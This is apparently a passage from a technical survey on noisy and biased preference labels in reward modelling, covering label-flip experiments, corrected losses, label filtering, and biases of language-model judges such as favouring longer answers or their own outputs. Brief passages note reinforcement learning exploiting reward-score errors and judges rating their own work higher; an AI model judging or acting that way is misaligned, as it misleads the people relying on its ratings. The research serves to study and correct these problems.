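Wu used HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons from Anthropic, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu reversed 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the training labels at random. The reward models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion.

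The average score gap between the preferred and the rejected answer shrank steadily as the noise grew. In Wu's fitted curves, the gap halved at 16.3 per cent reversed labels for DeBERTa and at 32.6 per cent for Gemma-2-2B. DeBERTa's accuracy on the test pairs fell much less, by 0.9 percentage points at 10 per cent noise, 2.5 points at 20 per cent and 4.5 points at 30 per cent. It reached chance only at 50 per cent. An engineer who watched only the accuracy would probably not notice the 0.9-point drop.

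Halving every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so a smaller gap is not harmful in itself. The random-flip formula also predicts roughly this shrinkage. The gap should halve at 25 per cent noise for a nearly even pair, and at 19 per cent for a pair with $p = 0.9$. The figure for Gemma is less certain than it looks, because it falls between 30 and 50 per cent, and Wu tested no noise levels in that range.

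Measured accuracy understates the harm because the test labels are noisy too. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators on only about 63 per cent of the comparisons. If the two groups erred independently and equally often, each was wrong about a quarter of the time. At that error rate, a true loss of 9 points in accuracy would show up as a loss of about 4.5 points.

The scores also came to follow answer length. The ordinary correlation between score and length was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.29 at 30 per cent noise. At 50 per cent noise it fell back to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores, was 0.39. Wu's headline comparison of 0.16 with 0.39 mixes the two measures and so exaggerates the rise. Labels at 50 per cent noise are random and can't teach a preference for long answers, so the tendency to rank answers by length there probably comes from the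 network itself.

To test whether the damage would affect a chatbot's answers, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. Wu then scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels, which favours the clean model. Selection by the clean model raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the noise increased and was effectively zero at 50 per cent. The corrupted models' own scores for their chosen answers kept rising with the number of candidates, because the highest score tends to rise as more answers are scored. The test doesn't include reinforcement learning, which could exploit errors in the scores much more.

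It mattered a great deal which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the 30 per cent of labels with the smallest score gaps, DeBERTa ranked 40 per cent of the test pairs differently from the clean model. Reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps changed 23 per cent of the rankings, and reversing 30 per cent at random changed 20 per cent. This is a concern if judges err mostly on close pairs. It is unclear why reversing the labels on close pairs had the largest effect, when one would expect those labels to hold the least information.

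The paper's title comes from a companion experiment on people. Fifty participants chose between two answers and then justified their choice, but on some trials the page showed them the answer they had rejected. They noticed the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, an effect called choice blindness. The result suggests that people hold many of these preferences weakly. It doesn't give an error rate for human labels, because ordinary labelling sites don't swap the answers.

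*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with graded labels. Annotators had placed each comparison on a seven-level scale, from −3 (much worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (much better). The reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, learns thresholds that divide the range of score gaps into seven intervals, one for each level. To add noise, the researchers replaced a share of the labels with random draws from the seven levels. A redrawn label has a three-in-seven chance of landing on the opposite side of zero, so the share of reversed preferences, given in the second column below, is much lower than the share of labels replaced.

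| Labels redrawn at random | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

RewardBench and RM-Bench test how often a reward model ranks the better answer higher. In Afsharrad and colleagues' results, the score at 25 per cent corruption matches the clean baseline on RM-Bench but is 3.9 points lower on RewardBench, although they write that performance matches the baseline. The drop may be partly chance, because RewardBench scores differed by about as much between conditions that should have been similar.

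Those conditions come from a second test, in which the researchers moved labels up or down by one level. When they moved every label, the RewardBench score was still 0.846. They call this systematic noise, but each label was equally likely to move either way, so the errors had no consistent direction. A one-level move also never reverses a preference. The test therefore shows tolerance for errors in the strength of a preference, which are a much easier problem than errors about which answer is better.

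Both experiments suggest that a reward model can tolerate random reversal of 10 to 20 per cent of its labels, and perhaps more, while losing a few points. In 2024, Shen, Sharma and Qin, whom Wu cites, had put the limit at 30 to 40 per cent.

### Correcting the loss

The oldest remedy is label smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with $1-e$ and $e$. With $e = 0.2$, the loss on a single label is smallest when the gap between the two responses' rewards is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Smoothing therefore keeps the reward model from predicting a preference with near certainty because of one label that may be wrong.

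Smoothing doesn't undo the flips, though. In the example with $p = 0.9$, the noisy labels average 0.74, and smoothing moves that average closer to one half, to 0.644. This shrinks the reward gap from 1.05 to 0.59, even further from the correct value of 2.20.

In 2024 Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan published robust DPO, which brought a correction from the theory of classification to direct preference optimization. Let $\ell(y)$ be the usual loss for a pair with label $y$, and $\ell(1-y)$ the loss it would have with the opposite label. The corrected loss is

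$$\tilde\ell(y) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(y) - e\,\ell(1-y)}{1-2e}.$$

If the true label is $y$, training uses $\tilde\ell(y)$ with probability $1-e$ and $\tilde\ell(1-y)$ with probability $e$. In the average weighted by these probabilities, the $\ell(1-y)$ terms cancel, leaving exactly $\ell(y)$. Statisticians call the corrected loss unbiased because its average on noisy data equals the original loss on clean data.

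With $e = 0.2$, the corrected loss has the same slope as the ordinary loss would have if the labels were 1.33 and −0.33 instead of 1 and 0. If 74 per cent of the labels are 1.33 and the rest are −0.33, they average 0.9, the original preference. But the model's predicted probability can never reach 1.33, so when a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, and it falls faster than the ordinary loss. A large network can lower this loss by memorising its training pairs, including the mislabelled ones.

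The correction is also sensitive to the assumed error rate. If the true rate is 10 per cent and the engineer assumes 20 per cent, the labels in the example average 0.82 and the correction raises this to 1.03. No finite reward gap fits that value either, so the reward model becomes overconfident however many labels it is trained on.

Another option, the absolute-error loss $|y - \sigma(s_a - s_b)|$, needs no estimate of the flip rate $e$. For any pair of scores, the losses for the two possible labels add up to 1, so random flips change an expected loss of $L$ to $(1-2e)L + e$, which is smallest at the same scores. When the reward model has a correct score gap of 3, a wrong label produces a gradient of size 0.045 with respect to the gap, compared with 0.95 under cross-entropy. But the gradient is just as small when the label is right and the gap of 3 is wrong, so confident mistakes take a long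 time to correct.

Müller and Kudenko tried this loss in VLM-PBRS without any gain, probably because showing the images in random order had already averaged out most of the judge's errors.

### Estimating a separate error rate for each label

All three losses assume that mistakes are equally likely on every example. A rate that varies is harder to handle, because noisy labels alone generally can't reveal it. If 74 per cent of the labels favour one answer, for example, that is compatible with $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, with $p = 0.8$ and $e = 0.1$, and with $p = 0.74$ and no errors, so we need other information to tell which is true.

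*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted labels, 5 per cent of the training data, to help correct noisy ones. For each answer, a small network predicts two error rates, one for good answers labelled bad and one for bad answers labelled good. The method uses these rates to estimate the true label from each noisy one. It then compares the estimates with the trusted labels and adjusts the predicted rates to bring the two sets closer together.

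The comparison uses optimal transport, a method for matching two collections of items with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch between an estimate and a trusted label depends on how far apart the two values are and how different the two answers are. An estimate for a medical answer should therefore resemble the trusted labels on similar medical answers. Once the rates settle, the reward model trains with the unbiased loss, using a separate pair of rates for each answer.

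Pan and colleagues used ratings of single answers as good or bad, rather than comparisons, and simulated the noise. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance in the clean test labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means the model predicts worse than a constant would.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
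| Unbiased loss with one error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the best rival with trusted labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using a single error rate for all pairs is better than ignoring the noise, but it loses much of the benefit of modelling pair-dependent noise, most clearly on HelpSteer. This is the most direct evidence for modelling noise that varies by pair, although the simulation suits the method. The researchers made the chance of a flip depend on the score another reward model gave the answer, and a network given the same kind of features can easily learn that pattern. A real judge's mistakes may depend on facts that those features don't capture.

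The main comparison for CleanRM also leaves out an obvious baseline, a reward model trained on the trusted labels alone. CleanRM starts from the internal features of an existing reward model, so a few trusted labels might be enough to train a fairly good one.

The improvement did carry over to a trained chatbot. Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B and tested how safely it handled harmful requests. Its safety score on HarmBench was 0.794 with CleanRM, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.665 with no correction.

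### Removing, reversing or reweighting suspect labels

Filtering out suspect labels avoids the need to correct every label. RIME, a method Cheng and colleagues published in 2024 for agents that learn from noisy preferences, relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn patterns shared by many labels before they memorise exceptions. A label that still has a high loss early in training is therefore suspect.

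Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, describe how RIME sets the threshold. Suppose every correct label has a loss of at most 0.3. The reward model then gives each correct label a probability of at least $e^{-0.3}$ (here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms), or 0.74. The opposite label has a probability of at most 0.26, and so a loss of at least 1.35. In general, if correct labels have a loss of at most $\rho$, wrong ones have a loss of at least

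$$-\log\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\log\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

An agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so new pairs can have a high loss just because they are unfamiliar. The program therefore adds to the threshold a tolerance that starts large and shrinks during training. In the version that Ghosh and colleagues use, the reward model trains on labels whose loss is below this threshold without changing them. Labels whose loss is above a second, higher threshold are so implausible that the program reverses them.

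Discarding or reversing labels with a high loss works only if the patterns the reward model learns first are correct. Suppose a vision-language model usually rates images higher when the robot's gripper is close to the door, even if the door is shut. The reward model learns that pattern first, so the few labels that correctly favour an open door have a high loss, and the filter discards or reverses them.

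Ghosh and colleagues saw something like this when they filtered the labels from their vision-language model without using any human labels, and agents did not improve significantly. They explain that the reward model had learned from unreliable labels and that filtering by its loss amplified the errors.

A variant of direct preference optimization called nrDPO keeps doubtful pairs but gives them less weight. A pair gets more weight if a fixed reference model strongly favours one answer, if that preference holds without most of the preceding conversation, and if the answers are similar in length. A stricter version also drops every pair whose label contradicts the reference model. With 30 per cent of the labels reversed at random, the stricter version's accuracy in ranking test pairs was 3.8 percentage points higher than that of ordinary direct preference optimization.

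When the labels are good, the strict version does worse than the ordinary method. With 10,000 clean pairs, it ranked 62.4 per cent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 66.9 per cent. A filter that discounts every label that disagrees with the reference model will lose some useful information.

The method was most useful on labels from two Llama 3.1 models, which contradicted the human label on slightly more than half of the pairs. Ordinary training on 5,000 of these labels left accuracy at about 50 per cent, while the strict version reached about 60. The unbiased loss cannot help when most labels are wrong, so the improvement must come from the reference model. The labels may also have been unusually poor, because they recorded which answer the Llama models assigned a higher probability rather than which answer was better.

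SelectiveRM, from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), checks each label against those of similar answers, whereas nrDPO uses a reference model. SelectiveRM matches labelled answers with the reward model's predictions and gives each match a penalty. The penalty is small if the labelled answer is like the one the prediction is for and the label agrees with the prediction. The program has to match only a fixed share of the data, say 80 per cent, so it leaves out the labels with the largest penalties, and they don't affect that round of training. A "bad" label on a clear, correct answer would get a large penalty if the reward model rates the most similar answers highly.

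On simulated noise, this raised $R^2$ from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Most of the gain came from dropping labels. A version that could drop labels but ignored how similar the answers were still reached 0.279 on HelpSteer. The later CleanRM experiments used different noise, and there SelectiveRM scored 0.286 on HelpSteer without trusted labels, almost as high as TrainRef's score with them.

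The best share of labels to keep is roughly 1 minus the error rate, so the engineer again needs to estimate the noise. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, which flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. It flagged 6 per cent of the labels in UltraFeedback, 39 per cent in HH-RLHF and 48 per cent in SHP, another collection of human preferences.

The two high figures probably overstate the errors. The count for HH-RLHF is 321,600, exactly twice its number of training pairs, so each answer seems to have entered the calculation separately as "chosen" or "rejected". An annotator may correctly reject a good answer because the other one was better, but that label looks wrong when the answer is judged alone.

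The low figures may miss another kind of error. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM can fail when noise resembles a consistent pattern. If a judge always prefers longer answers, its labels on similar answers agree with one another, and the correct labels stand out. Cleanlab has the same weakness. Filtering by the judge's own confidence differs from both methods because it uses information from the judge instead of the reward model.

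### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

Because plain filtering failed, Ghosh and colleagues added human labels for uncertain cases. Their method, PrefVLM, trains simulated robot arms on five tasks, such as opening a door or closing a drawer. A vision-language model compares two 50-step clips and labels the one that better fits the task description. Labels between the two thresholds count as uncertain, and people label a random selection of those pairs, within a fixed budget.

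The human labels also train two small layers on top of the vision-language model, so that its later labels fit the task better. The same layers learn to predict which action led from one image to the next. Without this second training task, success rates rose at first and then fell, because the robot's behaviour had come to differ from the clips people had labelled.

With 1,000 human labels, PrefVLM matched the success rates that PEBBLE, a method without machine labels, achieved with 2,000. Labels from the vision-language model alone had produced no meaningful success. When Ghosh and colleagues had people label random pairs instead of uncertain pairs, agents still did better than with PEBBLE at the same number of human labels, but worse than with the full method. The reduction in human labels therefore comes partly from the machine labels and the retrained layers, and partly from choosing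 which pairs people label.

A retrained vision-language model also helped with related tasks. After training on labels for closing a window, the model needed only 500 human labels for opening one, while PEBBLE needed 2,000 for a similar result. The judge was LIV, a 2023 model that measures how well an image matches a sentence but cannot reason about the image. A stronger judge might need fewer human labels, provided that the reward model can still be used to flag the judge's remaining mistakes as doubtful.

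## Are the errors random or systematic?

Corrected losses and filters work best when wrong labels look like exceptions. But some researchers expect a language model judge to make few random errors and many systematic ones, with many labels wrong in the same way. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nathan Lambert, 2025) gives the same contrast as a rule of thumb.

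One argument that the errors are systematic is that a language model judge produces all its labels with the same weights. Human annotators have different habits, so many of their mistakes cancel out. If the judge overrates long answers, it does so throughout the dataset, and the labels give the reward model no evidence to the contrary. Consistent answers to repeated comparisons don't show that the judge is accurate, because a judge with a firm bias would also give the same answer each time.

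A formula separates the two kinds of error. Let $g$ be the share of people who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, and $h$ the chance that the judge prefers it on one query. If an engineer averages $n$ independent replies, the expected squared distance between the average and $g$ is

$$(h-g)^2 + \frac{h(1-h)}{n}.$$

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between $h$ and $g$. Repeating the query and averaging the labels reduces only the variance. With $g = 0.7$ and $h = 0.4$, the expected squared error is 0.33 for one query and 0.11 for ten, and it never falls below the squared bias of 0.09.

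This definition also includes random flips, which rarely change which answer ranks higher. The dispute is about errors that rank the wrong answer higher on many pairs for the same reason.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

The two judges from earlier are both right 60 per cent of the time. One errs at random, with a 40 per cent chance of error on any query, while the other gets the same 40 per cent of pairs wrong every time.

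| | Random errors | Fixed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one label | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the majority of 11 labels | 75% | 60% |
| Two runs agree | 52% of pairs | 100% of pairs |
| Five runs all agree | 9% of pairs | 100% of pairs |
| Accuracy when five runs all agree | 88% | 60% |

An engineer who chose between them by repetition alone would pick the judge that averaging cannot improve.

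An engineer can measure how many of a judge's errors recur and how many vary by running it twice on a sample of pairs with known answers. If the two runs disagree on a share $d$ of the pairs, exactly one of the two labels is wrong on each of those pairs. So $d/2$ of a run's labels are errors that the other run avoided, and the rest of its errors occurred in both runs. A judge that is wrong on 20 per cent of pairs and disagrees with itself on 5 per cent makes the same mistake twice on 17.5 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B repeated every preference label in JudgeSense at temperature 0, so any mistakes it made there also recurred.

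Errors that a judge repeats whenever it sees the same pair don't always mislead a reward model, because they can still cancel out across pairs if they have nothing in common. They don't cancel out if the judge always prefers the longer answer. If the longer answer is better in 60 per cent of the pairs, a reward model that scores answers by length fits every label, including the 40 per cent that are wrong, and more labels from the same judge won't correct it.

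*HRLAIF* (2024) gives an early sign that the errors are systematic. Its AI labels agreed closely with human preferences on some categories of prompt but were notably deficient on others, mainly because the judge was poor at identifying the more helpful answer. According to Patel, training on such labels made chatbots less harmful but sometimes less correct.

The claim that people have little bias is weaker. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's state can shift preferences in a consistent direction on certain prompts, and that raters working under the same conditions can share the shift. A reward model would learn this shift just as it learns a judge's bias. The argument rests on related research on noisy labels rather than a measurement, but the human voters behind JudgeSense did tend to choose the longer answer.

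### What swapping the options removes

Suppose a judge compares a concise answer with a long one, and the log-odds that it prefers the concise answer are the sum of three parts. The concise answer's better content adds 0.5. Its position adds 1.5 if it comes first and subtracts 1.5 if it comes second. The judge's preference for length subtracts 1.

| Log-odds of preferring the concise answer | Concise first | Concise second | Average |
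|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with order bias only | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Judge with order bias and length bias | 1.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

Averaging the log-odds over both orders removes the order bias exactly. Averaging the probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did, also stops the label from favouring either position, but it weakens the preference. The first judge's soft label would be 0.57, while its preference based on content alone corresponds to 0.62. For the second judge, the average still favours the long answer, because swapping the order doesn't change the answers' lengths.

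If the content and length parts are both zero, the average is also zero, which shows that the judge's labels carry no information. In VLM-PBRS, the judge's labels were nearly this uninformative on two tasks.

Asking the judge to ignore the order of the answers is a weaker remedy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges still favoured the answer labelled A, even though the prompt warned against such bias.

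*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) defines length bias as a preference for longer answers even when quality is equal, and warns that it can teach a chatbot to write far more than the user needs. An engineer can reduce it by comparing answers of similar length, or by estimating how much length adds to the judge's preference and subtracting that. Both methods assume that length isn't what people wanted, but a longer answer sometimes contains more information. In Wu's experiments, scores came to follow length after purely random label flips, so a reward model that favours length doesn't prove that the judge did.

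The wording of the instructions can also bias every label in the same direction. Averaging labels over several wordings reduces bias specific to one wording, but not bias that all of them share.

Some biases have no obvious test comparable to swapping the order of the answers. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared real users' engagement on online platforms with the qualities that language models associate with popular answers. The models' preferences were internally consistent but didn't necessarily match what users engaged with, and may have given too much weight to explicit logical presentation. Engagement is a poor measure of quality, but the mismatch could only have been found using outside data.

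### Telling a judge who wrote the answer

A judge might favour answers it takes to be its own. This is hard to test with ordinary text, because a model's answers may also be better than others or have a style that the judge likes. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having judges rate selections of story elements instead of prose. Each of ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made 30 selections of 20 elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. The models' tastes were recognisable, since a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

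When the selections' authors were not named, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost all selections similar ratings. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

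With those two judges included, average self-preference was 0.18 points, but this was no longer statistically significant once the analysis let self-preference differ between judges. The same analysis found large differences between judges, so a particular judge may still favor its own outputs even if the average is near zero.

The second experiment varied the author label. For each judge, the researchers matched 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had rated almost equally. Each selection appeared three times as "your own selection" and three times as the work of "another language model". All ten judges gave higher ratings to selections labeled as their own, by an average of 0.43 points over 4,800 ratings. The true author had no detectable effect on the ratings. Compared with their unlabeled ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 rated selections higher when they were labeled "your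 own", GPT-5.5 rated them lower when they were labeled "another language model", and six judges did both.

A repeat with research proposals, rated from 1 to 10, found a smaller effect of 0.20 points on the overall rating. Feasibility ratings shifted by 0.12 points in the opposite direction.

The obvious remedy is to leave the author out of the prompt. A rubric describing the lowest and highest rating for each quality wasn't enough to prevent the bias in the main experiment. In ordinary chatbot training, both answers usually come from the same model, so an author label would apply to both and its effect would largely cancel out. The bias matters more when the two answers come from different models, or when a judge compares its own revision with another author's original.

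### Judges that favour their own captions

Hiding the author doesn't help if the judge responds to something in the text itself. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve vision-language models each caption the same 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human reference captions and once without, giving 1,296,000 scores. To separate preference from quality, the researchers put the judges' average scores on a common scale and measured how far each judge's average for one model's captions differed from the other judges' averages for the same captions.

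All twelve models favoured their own captions, both with and without the references. If each were equally likely to land above or below the average, all twelve would land above it once in 4,096 times. With references, self-preference ranged from 0.49 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o near the bottom at 0.55. These figures measure how much a judge stands out from the other eleven, not how many points it adds to its own captions. InternVL was a clear outlier, since the highest possible value among twelve judges is 3.32, but the number of points it added could still be small.

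In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that mistook some wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. It then gave the caption full marks, while most of the other judges scored it below their usual average. The high score may come from a repeated error rather than favouritism, because a model that misreads an image when writing a caption will probably misread it again when scoring. That could also explain why the selections from a fixed list showed no self-preference on average, since they contained no facts to get wrong.

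The preference extended to related models. When four models built on Qwen scored one another, nine of the twelve scores were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that had inherited parts of its training data or pipeline. Replacing a judge with a closely related model may therefore keep much of the bias.

Koyama and colleagues also combined five judges, with weights fitted to human ratings. Self-preference fell to 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone in the setting without references. The rank correlation with human ratings hardly changed, at 0.564 against 0.561 on one test set and 0.590 against 0.615 on another. Combining judges can therefore reduce self-preference without removing other errors they share.

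### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

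Even unrelated people would pick the same wrong option more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Random choice is therefore a weak baseline for testing whether judges' errors are related. A preference label has only two options, so two judges who are both wrong about a pair always agree, and the useful measure is how often they are wrong about the same pair.

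Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench. The judges' majority vote was right on 92.7 per cent of the pairs, while the best single judge was right on 95.5 per cent. If the judges had had the same error rates but made their errors independently, the majority vote would have been right on 99.5 per cent.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to prevent shared errors. On a second task, deciding how one sentence relates to another, the errors of two judges from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. The panel remained equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes when the wording was changed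 or the temperature raised, and having the judges reason step by step reduced this to 1.9.

Some of this correlation comes from hard questions rather than from bias the models share. Kohli also drew ten human labels independently at random for each question, and these were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three tasks. The judges' panel was worth 2.2 to 2.5 votes on the same tasks, so difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the correlation.

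Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, enlarged the panel to 32 judges and found that it was still worth only about two votes by a similar measure. They also make the best case for panels. Starting with the five or seven most accurate judges, they replaced up to two with judges whose errors were more different. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, yet the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their measured diversity rose by 25 to 56 per cent. Choosing judges by their errors instead of by company can therefore improve a panel, but it requires questions with known answers, and the gain in accuracy is small.

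### Random and biased labels in training

Correlated errors show that biases exist, but they don't show how much more the biases harm training than the same number of random errors would. The simulation design in *ABC-Align* (2026) makes the expected difference easy to calculate. Each item has 20 features, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them. A biased teacher labels pairs of items using the true weights plus a fixed error whose size the researchers can vary. The teacher always gives the same label to the same pair.

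The following figures come from the geometry of that design. The vector of true weights typically has a length of about 4.5. Adding a fixed error of length about 3.2, roughly at right angles to that vector, makes the teacher wrong on 20 per cent of pairs. A reward model trained on its labels learns the teacher's weights and ranks about 20 per cent of new pairs wrongly, however much data it gets. If 20 per cent of correct labels had been flipped at random instead, the learned weights would be smaller but point in the right direction. With enough data, the reward model would rank almost every new pair correctly.

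In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether a real judge's errors are random or systematic. They train image generators by direct preference optimization and compare labels with 20 per cent flipped at random to labels from a Qwen vision-language model that are right about 80 per cent of the time. They conclude that the judge's errors are systematic and that methods built for random noise don't suit them. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent comparison for the reward models of chatbots or game agents. Afsharrad and colleagues tested "systematic" noise, but it moved labels up or down at random, so their test doesn't provide that comparison.

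### Correcting the labels with a human sample

Pham and colleagues correct the bias with a small set of human labels. Suppose there are $N$ pairs, all with an AI label $\hat z$, and people have labelled a random $n$ of them, with labels $z$. Pairs without a human label keep $\hat z$ as the target in training. For the others, the target is

$$\hat z + \frac{N}{n}\,(z - \hat z).$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, the judge always prefers the longer answer, while people prefer the concise one 60 per cent of the time. People label 100 of the pairs. If 1 stands for the concise answer and 0 for the longer one, the 900 unlabelled pairs have a target of 0. A labelled pair has a target of 10 if the person chose the concise answer and 0 if the person agreed with the judge. About 60 pairs have a target of 10, so the average over all 1,000 is about 0.6, which matches the rate at which people prefer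 the concise answer.

The method doesn't require anyone to know what the bias is. In the paper's experiments, image generators trained this way matched those trained entirely on human labels and occasionally did better. But the correction is only as precise as the human sample. In the example, the average of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.05. With only ten labelled pairs of this kind, the standard error would have been 0.15. A bias that affects a small class of pairs can therefore remain after correction, even if the human sample is large overall.

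Each of the usual remedies depends on an assumption that an engineer can test.

| Remedy | Assumption | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Show both orders equally often | The judge still responds to the content | The averaged labels are no better than chance |
| Use judges from different families | Their errors differ | Unanimous labels are wrong nearly as often as single labels |
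| Give explicit criteria | The judge applies them as written | An irrelevant detail, such as an author label, still changes the verdict |
| Correct with a human sample | The human labels express the intended preference | Later outcomes contradict the corrected labels |

A similar test could show whether a given judge's errors are mostly random or mostly systematic. The accuracy of its majority label should keep rising with more queries if the errors are mostly random, but soon level off if they are mostly systematic. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, agreement with human labels hardly changed between four and sixteen chains of reasoning, which suggests mostly systematic errors, at least for a judge from 2023.

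The best evidence against a large harmful bias is that, in academic work, models trained on synthetic preference data perform about as well as those trained on human data. Lambert notes this result, but adds that leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Such comparisons can miss a bias if a language model also grades the models. Kim and colleagues found that language model judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake.

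## Do the judgements follow small changes in the environment?

An agent changes its surroundings in small steps, such as moving one square or pulling a drawer out by a centimetre. A learned reward can guide the agent only if the labels used to train it reflect these steps. A judge can miss a small change that matters, for example by treating a state in which the agent holds the key as no better than the state before. It can also react to a change that doesn't matter, such as a new camera angle, a cup left on the table or a reworded description of the same scene.

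A judge that misses small changes can have the same overall accuracy as one that overreacts to them, but the remedies differ. Missed changes call for a more detailed view of the state or pairs of states that differ more, while overreaction calls for a less detailed view.

### When an even split is the right answer

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge should choose each of two states about half the time if their values are almost equal. The table shows the model's predictions for three score gaps.

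| Score gap | Chance of preferring the better state | Chance that two runs disagree | Queries for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 49.9% | about 1,080 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 47.0% | 43 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 21.0% | 3 |

If one step towards the key is worth 0.1, a judge that fits the preference model exactly will contradict itself about that step half the time, although its soft labels will still be correct.

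When nothing relevant has changed, a confident reversal is more worrying than a marginal one. Suppose an engineer turns the camera slightly and the judge's preference for one state moves from 0.55 to 0.45. The log-odds shift by only 0.40, which a slight change of wording might also cause. A move from 0.95 to 0.05 is a shift of 5.9, which under the Bradley-Terry model would require a large change in the states' values. A flip rate based on majority labels counts each case as one flipped label.

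When the language model misses a change that determines whether the task succeeds, its votes stay evenly split between the two states. An engineer can't detect this error from the votes alone and has to know which change mattered.

### Motif: judging by captions

Klissarov and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as the judge, and it compared only the text messages that NetHack prints on about 10 to 20 per cent of its screens. The reward model also took only these messages as input, so two states with the same message got the same score whatever else was different. Neither model could detect a step towards the stairs that printed no new message. But the design also prevents the layout of the map from skewing the judgements.

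The judge can miss a detail even in a short message. In one published reply, Llama 2 preferred a message about "a staircase up" and an orcish helmet to "It's solid stone." Its explanation was that the staircase might let the player descend deeper into the dungeon, but a staircase up leads the other way. Klissarov and colleagues present this reply as an example of foresight. The preference may well be right, since a helmet is useful, but the explanation overlooks the word "up". The judge did better when it abstained from choosing between an empty message and "It's solid stone."

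They then processed the scores heavily before giving them to any agent. Messages in the lower half of the score distribution earned no reward. For the rest, the program divided the score by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the episode, so a message earned an eighth as much the second time. The threshold removes noise among the low scores, but it also removes information. Kicking the kitten that accompanies the player ranked near the bottom, and after thresholding it earned the same zero as a dull message. Dividing by the count mattered more, because without it agents got stuck in endless loops, trying to use objects that the game's settings didn't let them use.

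The scores also favoured longer messages, even though length is irrelevant. Still, agents trained on this reward alone earned a higher game score than agents trained on the game score itself. Labels that leave out most steps can evidently be enough if the events they cover are worth pursuing.

Klissarov and colleagues also changed the prompt. When they told the judge to prefer agents that gather gold, the trained agent collected 106 per cent more gold than it did with a prompt that gave no hints. Telling the judge to prefer combat raised the number of monsters killed by 150 per cent. The labels therefore followed relevant changes in the instructions.

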